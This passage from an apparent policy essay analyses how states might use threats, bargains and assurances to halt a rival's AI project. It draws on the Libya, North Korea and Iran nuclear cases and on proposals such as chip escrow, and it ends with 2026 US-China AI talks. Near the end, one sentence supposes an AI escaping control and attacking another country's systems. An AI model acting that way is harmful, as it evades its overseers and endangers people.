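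The deterrence figures may also count as successes some cases in which a government never planned to attack, which would make deterrence look too effective, and they omit threats that prevented a crisis altogether. The figures are therefore consistent with the common view but don't prove it. This uncertainty should not do much to reassure a state trying to stop an AI project, because a rival that has already ignored several warnings is probably a stubborn one.

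### Libya's bargain

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedents for halting the development of a dangerous technology part-way. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month, American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of Libyan equipment and documents to Tennessee.

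The talks began in March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, but the threat of force was probably not Libya's only motive. Libya had already offered to give up its chemical weapons during secret talks in 1999, when no invasion was in prospect. It had been under sanctions for years and wanted them lifted. The United States removed most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

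Denial helped too. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libyan centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The interception exposed Libya's supplier and made further progress harder, when Libya was still far from having a bomb.

Libya probably gave up its weapons programme mainly because of the bargain it was offered. It stood to gain relief from sanctions, and it was giving up little because the programme had made poor progress. A similar bargain would be much harder to reach over a leading AI project, because the project would be making good progress and its owner would already be profiting from it.

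### North Korea's partial freeze

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for weapons. If the bombing had led to war, North Korean artillery might have devastated Seoul. The two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

Inspectors confirmed that the freeze at Yongbyon held for about eight years. During that time, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. The reactors it had been promised also fell far behind schedule. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of cheating. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

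The bargain succeeded in stopping the part of the programme that inspectors were watching. Threats of punishment were weak because North Korea could inflict so much harm in return, and decades of sanctions have not changed its mind. Perry World House reported in November 2026 that North Korea shows no interest in slowing its work on missiles and other ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

### The attacks on Iran

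Iran has faced all three methods. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors found that Iran was complying. The United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report by the UN's nuclear inspectors, estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten bombs.

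In spring 2025, Donald Trump gave Iran 60 days to agree to a new deal. Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the deadline by Trump's count and two days before the next scheduled talks. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes most of Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged.

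The damage seems to have stopped enrichment, at least for a time. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said they had stopped because the plants no longer worked. That is denial, because it did not require Iran to concede anything. But the most highly enriched uranium probably survived the attacks, and inspectors lost track of it. By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. An agreement to resume inspections was reached in September, but Iran ended it barely ten weeks later.

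The second round of attacks has not produced a settlement either. The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline.

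The dispute was still unresolved in early December. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that an Iranian naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and promised to break an American naval blockade. The commander said five or six ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month (about 120 a day) before the war. Each side is now putting economic pressure on the other and waiting for it to concede. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), Iran's foreign minister says that Iran does not trust the United States and wants it to meet seven demands or first take steps to build confidence.

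Iran has also refused the concession that would matter most. It will not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June 2026, but in November they still had no access to any of the sites bombed in 2025, or to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared that year. The IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

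Bombing therefore achieved some denial, while punishment has so far failed to win a lasting agreement. The 2015 deal did less physical damage than bombing, but it let outsiders count the uranium. An attack on an AI project could likewise do more damage than a deal but leave outsiders less able to track what remains. Data centres resemble Iran's enrichment plants because they are large and visible, but a model's weights are more like the missing uranium. Their owner could move them before an attack, and could also copy them.

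### Redrawing the demand around a future step

A deterring state can avoid some of the difficulty of compellence by demanding that its rival not take the next step, so the rival keeps what it has built. "Stop where you are" is also clearer than "go back", which leaves open how far back to go.

The penalty can also be smaller. In the earlier example, where a state could choose slower research under human direction, a penalty of just over 20, imposed with certainty, was enough to make recursion unattractive. Stopping the nearly finished project in the table above took a penalty of 69.

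However, the steps that outsiders can see most easily are often ones that AI developers have already taken:

| Demand | Type of threat | How easily outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Close the largest existing data centres | Compellence | Fairly easily |
| Stop using AI agents in AI research | Compellence | With great difficulty |
| Build no data centre above a certain size | Deterrence, if none that large exists or is under construction | Fairly easily |
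| Do not let AI research run without human researchers | Deterrence, for now | With great difficulty |

This complicates David Abecassis's proposal to draw the red line at chipmaking or the concentration of chips. A red line that covered existing factories and data centres would require compellence. One that covered only new ones would still be deterrence, but it would leave each side with enough compute to keep improving its models. MIRI objects that the red line at recursion comes about as late as anyone could react. The gap between AI that writes ordinary software and AI that could produce a disabling cyberweapon may be very small.

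The chance to deter a recursion will not last indefinitely. OpenAI already relies heavily on AI agents in its research and plans to automate it further. If developers hand over their research to AI gradually, an early demand is deterrence, but two years later the same demand may require a company to dismantle the way it works. American officials might see even the early demand as compellence, because it would require American companies to drop a plan they have already announced and raised money for.

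MIRI asks why governments have not already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Governments may not yet believe that superintelligence is close. If so, they could be waiting for evidence that will arrive only when deterrence is no longer possible.

### Partial compliance and secret work

A government under pressure might stop only the parts of an AI project that others can see. It could cancel a large training run while its researchers keep working on better algorithms, much as North Korea froze its reactor but pursued uranium enrichment. Schelling notes that a demand to stop altogether is clear when the activity is simple, such as flying spy planes, but ambiguous when the activity is complex and hard to observe, as AI research is.

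Even a small secret project could eventually undo a halt. Suppose a state closes its main project but secretly keeps a tenth of the compute and gets no new chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the secret project would take about 2.1 years to match what the main project could do when it closed. If the halt slowed the efficiency gain to 1.5 times a year, this would take about 5.7 years. A halt that covers only large training runs would therefore delay the state much less than one that also slows research.

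A halted AI project would also be easy to resume. Libya could not quickly rebuild its nuclear programme after the equipment was shipped to Tennessee, but an AI developer could hand over its weights and keep a copy. Schelling suggests that when compliance has to last, the target can offer a pledge or hostage that it will lose if it breaks its word. Chips would make a better pledge than weights because inspectors can count them and nobody can copy them. A state in an AI race might store some of its chips in a neutral country or put them under joint control. It would be reluctant to do this unless its rival did the same, since it would otherwise fall behind.

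The threatening state must also be able to end the pressure when the target complies and restart it if the target cheats. Export controls suit this fairly well, because a government can release chips in instalments. Sabotage is harder to restart, because the target may find and close the saboteur's way in during the pause.

MIRI points out that inspections a state accepts under threat need especially careful checking. The state has an incentive to show inspectors only the sites they already know about. The Iranian case suggests that carrying out the threat may also end any existing inspections. A government that bombed one data centre could find it harder to learn what was happening in the others.

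### Governments that must restrain their own companies

A demand to halt an American AI project would go to the US government, which does not run the project. Schelling saw a similar difficulty in Vietnam. The United States bombed North Vietnam to weaken the Vietcong, the insurgents in the South, without knowing how much control the North had over them, and the North Vietnamese government may not have known either.

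A state trying to halt a rival's AI project can demand a result and let the rival government work out how to achieve it, but compliance is then hard to judge. If China demanded that American AI stop improving so quickly and progress then slowed, nobody could be sure whether the US government had complied or the research had become harder. A demand for a particular action, such as cutting the power to three named data centres, would be easier to check, but a company could more easily get around it by moving the work elsewhere.

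Governments do not decide as a single person would. Schelling points out that Japan's surrender in 1945 depended on a shift in power within its government as well as on changes of mind. A threat against an AI project might strengthen officials who already wanted to restrain the companies, or it might discredit them, because their opponents could accuse them of giving in to a foreign power. In the 1950s, American leaders would have been glad to be rid of Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by Taiwan, but Chinese pressure made them more determined to defend it.

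A demand can be less humiliating to accept if it is private and somewhat vague. A government also has a better excuse for halting an AI project than for halting most others, because it can say, perhaps truthfully, that it fears losing control of the project. Developers have already paused their own work for safety reasons, so another pause need not look like surrender. But the two governments would have to agree in private on exactly what had stopped, and a company told only that the pause was a safety measure would expect to resume once it had fixed the problem.

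### What players did when a rival was close

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

Participants questioned whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American system was really AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. A compellent threat would depend on the same judgements, since a government cannot set a sensible deadline for halting a project whose progress it does not understand.

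Many participants recommended speeding up American AI with more investment, looser energy regulations and access to sensitive or classified data. This would make it harder to persuade China to stop, because China could expect to lose the race if it complied. Participants who worried most about falling behind favoured either this approach or action against China's progress. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

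The exercises simulated decisions from an American point of view, so they are weak evidence of what a president would do and weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond. They suggest that a government could be divided between wanting its rival to stop and wanting to win. Predd and colleagues add that participants who expected a lasting first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures include much of the work of deciding what to demand and how to verify compliance.

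## The promises that make threats work

A government that threatens a rival over an AI project also promises, whether or not it says so, that the rival will not suffer if it complies. This promise is called assurance. Washington would have no reason to comply with a Chinese threat if it expected China to sabotage American data centres anyway, or to race ahead as soon as American work stopped.

### Threats that undermine their own promises

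In the running example with a prize of 100, an expected punishment of more than 35 was enough to make a state hold back, assuming it would not be punished if it did. If a state that holds back still faces a chance r of punishment, holding back reduces its expected punishment by only (q − r)F, so that amount must exceed 35.

Suppose the punishment would do 100 units of harm, and a state would gain between 30 and 40 units from racing. If the state sees a 50 per cent chance of punishment for racing and a 10 per cent chance for holding back, racing adds 40 units of expected harm and the threat works. Now suppose the deterring state moves more forces into position and talks more aggressively. The chance of punishment for racing rises to 80 per cent, but the chance for holding back rises to 50 per cent. Racing now adds only 30 units of expected harm, so the stronger threat fails.

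In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly describes an assurance dilemma in which making a threat more believable makes the promise not to carry it out less believable. One of Pauly's cases is Iraq, which the UN Security Council kept under sanctions after the 1991 Gulf War while demanding that it give up its weapons of mass destruction. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on those weapons. The next year, Congress made supporting Saddam Hussein's removal American policy, and Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors. American investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned stockpiles in 1991. Saddam had other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping Iran unsure, but the United States had given him little reason to prove that he had disarmed.

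Libya's bargain looked like a success for assurance until 2011, when NATO bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising and rebels killed him. North Korea said at the time that the West had tricked Libya into disarming.

For AI, the dilemma is most severe with sabotage. Code hidden in a rival's data centres makes the threat of an attack more believable, but it stays there after the rival complies, so a promise not to attack is harder to believe. Export controls have less of this problem, because the rival can see a government issue the licences.

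### A state that cannot bind its future self

A promise can also fail because the state making it is about to become much stronger. James Fearon and Robert Powell have shown that this commitment problem can cause a war even if neither side is misinformed about the other.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won. War is therefore worth 40 to each, and both would rather split the prize peacefully. But one state is about to finish an AI project that will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. War would then be worth 80 to it, so it would accept no smaller share, and its rival could hope for 20 at most. The rival does better to fight now for an expected 40. Both would prefer a lasting even split, but the stronger state would have no reason to honour it once the project was finished.

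In this example, a state attacks when it expects to lose more from the shift in power (40) than both sides together would lose from war (20). A nuclear war could be so destructive that no shift would be large enough to justify it. Sabotage causes far smaller losses, so a much smaller shift could justify it, although sabotage would probably only postpone the problem.

### Two cases for American restraint

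*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might solve its side of this problem. Patell works at GovAI and Guest at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both AI policy research organisations. By restraint they mean that the United States would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy to do so. They call such a threat "trampling".

In the hard case, the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage and would want to use it to trample the rival. In the case considered more realistic, the rival doubts whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would use it that way. The rival might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise only has to last until the rival catches up.

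Their appendix models a rival that worries that a restrained American government might turn aggressive. The rival refrains from attacking as long as the chance of this is no higher than the cost of attacking divided by the cost of being trampled. The same comparison can include the other doubts. Suppose that being trampled would cost China 100 and that an attack would remove the danger:

| Chance that the US gets a decisive advantage | Chance of American aggression China would tolerate if attacking costs 50 | If attacking costs 5 |
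|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 81 per cent | 62 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 49 per cent | Any | 10 per cent |

The middle column supports Patell and Guest's argument that uncertainty makes restraint more feasible. In its bottom row, China would hold back even if it were sure the United States was hostile. But Patell and Guest are writing about preventing a war, and the last column is closer to covert sabotage. If China would lose little by attacking, the United States has to be very reassuring even when China has serious doubts about the technology.

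### Which promises would bind

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why ordinary promises may fail. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a state once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance tempts existing leaders.

They then compare four ways in which a state can use costs to support a promise:

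| Method | When the state pays | Whether it would restrain an aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks the promise | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from trampling |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible costs, such as a deposit | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Only if the deposit is large enough |

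Sunk costs can show that a state is serious about a threat, because a bluffer may be unwilling to incur them. They don't show that a state will keep a promise of restraint, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked early. It would accept the costs, wait until it had the advantage, and then use it.

A public pledge has a similar weakness. In the basic model, peaceful and aggressive states make the same pledge, so the rival can't tell from it which kind it faces. The pledge works only by making betrayal unprofitable. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought.

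The most complete solution would be what Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes trampling impossible. American AI systems could lack the abilities needed for it, or refuse to use them. But developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably. China would also have to confirm that there were no secret models, and that the permitted ones would not help to design weapons or build successors that lacked the same limits.

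### From congressional oversight to chips held abroad

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, which set out how developers want their models to behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and allow more congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes. Regular diplomacy would let China check whether American intentions were changing.

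Congress could also insist on a say before a first strike. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. New rules could also alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

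Their more speculative proposals would put more at stake:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.
- **Active shields.** Weapons would work only in response to an attack. They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and nobody could be able to trick them. A missile that disables itself over certain territory would be easier to trust, because it only has to know where it is.
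- **Automatic degradation.** Important American assets, such as military data centres, would lock or destroy themselves after an American first strike.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a rough precedent for automatic punishment. UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and they did return in 2025. But an automatic punishment that disabled a country's military data centres after a false alarm would do harm much faster than sanctions.

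Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be difficult in the hard case, though perhaps possible with a lot of policy work and technical breakthroughs. With realistic uncertainty, it might be enough to keep a rival just below the point where it would attack. They do not claim that restraint is the best strategy, and they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the more speculative measures today.

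They concentrate on the government even though companies build American AI, partly because rivals may not see much difference between the two. They cite research that found Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. Promises from Washington might therefore reassure Beijing more than the companies' independence would suggest, but a company's boasts could also undo that reassurance.

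### What the deterring state must promise

If the United States stopped its project under a Chinese threat, it would need a promise it could trust that China would not take the lead. China is close enough behind that it might have the chance to break that promise within a year.

Suppose holding back is worth 20 to the United States if China keeps its promise, but −60 if China breaks it and wins. Racing is still worth 55. If the United States sees an even chance of betrayal, holding back is worth −20 on average, so China must threaten an expected punishment above 75 instead of 35. Each extra ten percentage points of doubt raises that threshold by 8.

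China could make its promise easier to believe by stopping its own project at the same time and letting inspectors count its chips. But China would have the type shift problem too, because a later leader could restart the project, just as the United States left the agreement with Iran after a change of president.

A halt would be safer for the United States to accept if it kept its chips and model weights, so that it could restart quickly if China cheated. But China would have the same reason to worry about an American restart. The two governments could begin with short pauses and extend them as inspections succeeded, which would leave less at stake at each step. Short pauses would be less useful late in an intelligence recursion, when whoever restarted first might finish within weeks.

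### Rewards and pledges not to attack

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protecting the projects, threatening retaliation, and "reassuring and rewarding." For the third, a leading state could be open about its work or share technology, so that its rivals would gain more from leaving the project alone than from attacking it.

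Suppose China sees a 40 per cent chance that the United States would turn against it after an American success, causing it a loss of 100, while a preventive attack would mean a loss of 35. The expected loss from not attacking is 40, so China attacks. If it also expects a benefit of 10 in the other 60 per cent of cases, the expected loss falls to 34 and it holds back. Patell and Guest give the example of AI that helps to eradicate diseases, which would benefit China too.

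A promise to share the benefits later is hard to believe, like any other promise from a state that expects to dominate. Sharing chips or models in advance is more believable, but it strengthens the rival. Medicines and cheap access to ordinary AI services may be the best compromise, since they are valuable and would do less to help China build weapons.

Mazarr's resilience strategy includes formal, mutual pledges not to attack AI projects. The United States and China could also explain their plans publicly, show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr accepts that the pledges would not be enough by themselves because there is too little trust.

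India and Pakistan have a comparable agreement. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Bombing a listed reactor would obviously violate the agreement, whereas a government that corrupted a rival's training run could deny it. A pledge not to attack AI projects would also remove the threat on which mutual assured AI malfunction depends. Such a pledge suits a government that fears a preventive war more than it fears its rival's AI.

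### Staying vulnerable or becoming harder to attack

Mazarr also recommends hiding and hardening AI infrastructure, which would leave a state with less to lose if its rival broke the pledge. But this conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction, which depends on AI projects staying exposed.

The disagreement is partly about which state's fear matters more. Hardening reassures the racing state that nobody can easily destroy its project, but leaves its rival with less protection if the project turns out to be a bid for dominance. Escrow reassures the rival but leaves the racing state more exposed, because it deliberately puts its chips where it could lose them.

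Hiding a data centre makes it harder to reassure a rival than fortifying it does. A state can let inspectors into a fortified building, but not into one whose existence it denies. A government that wanted both protection and trust could therefore fortify its data centres and declare all of them. It would then be giving potential attackers a list of targets, as India and Pakistan do with their nuclear facilities.

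### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out chip controls. Trump and Xi approved the incident channel and the AI dialogue at the White House later that week, and the next exchange is due by November.

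*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly in vocabulary, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

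Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for human control of AI, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Even the agreement Bessent described would allow a president to personally order a first strike designed by AI.

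Lonergan compares the September measures to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to make rivals less secretive and prevent accidental escalation. An incident channel could help if one country's AI escaped control and attacked systems in the other, because the first government could explain that it had not ordered the attack. The two governments could also choose to use the channel to give private assurances during a dispute over sabotage.

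None of these commitments covers what the United States would do with a decisive advantage, or what China would do if American developers stopped. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the United States tightened its chip controls the same week. Trump and Xi still had to settle tariffs and were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
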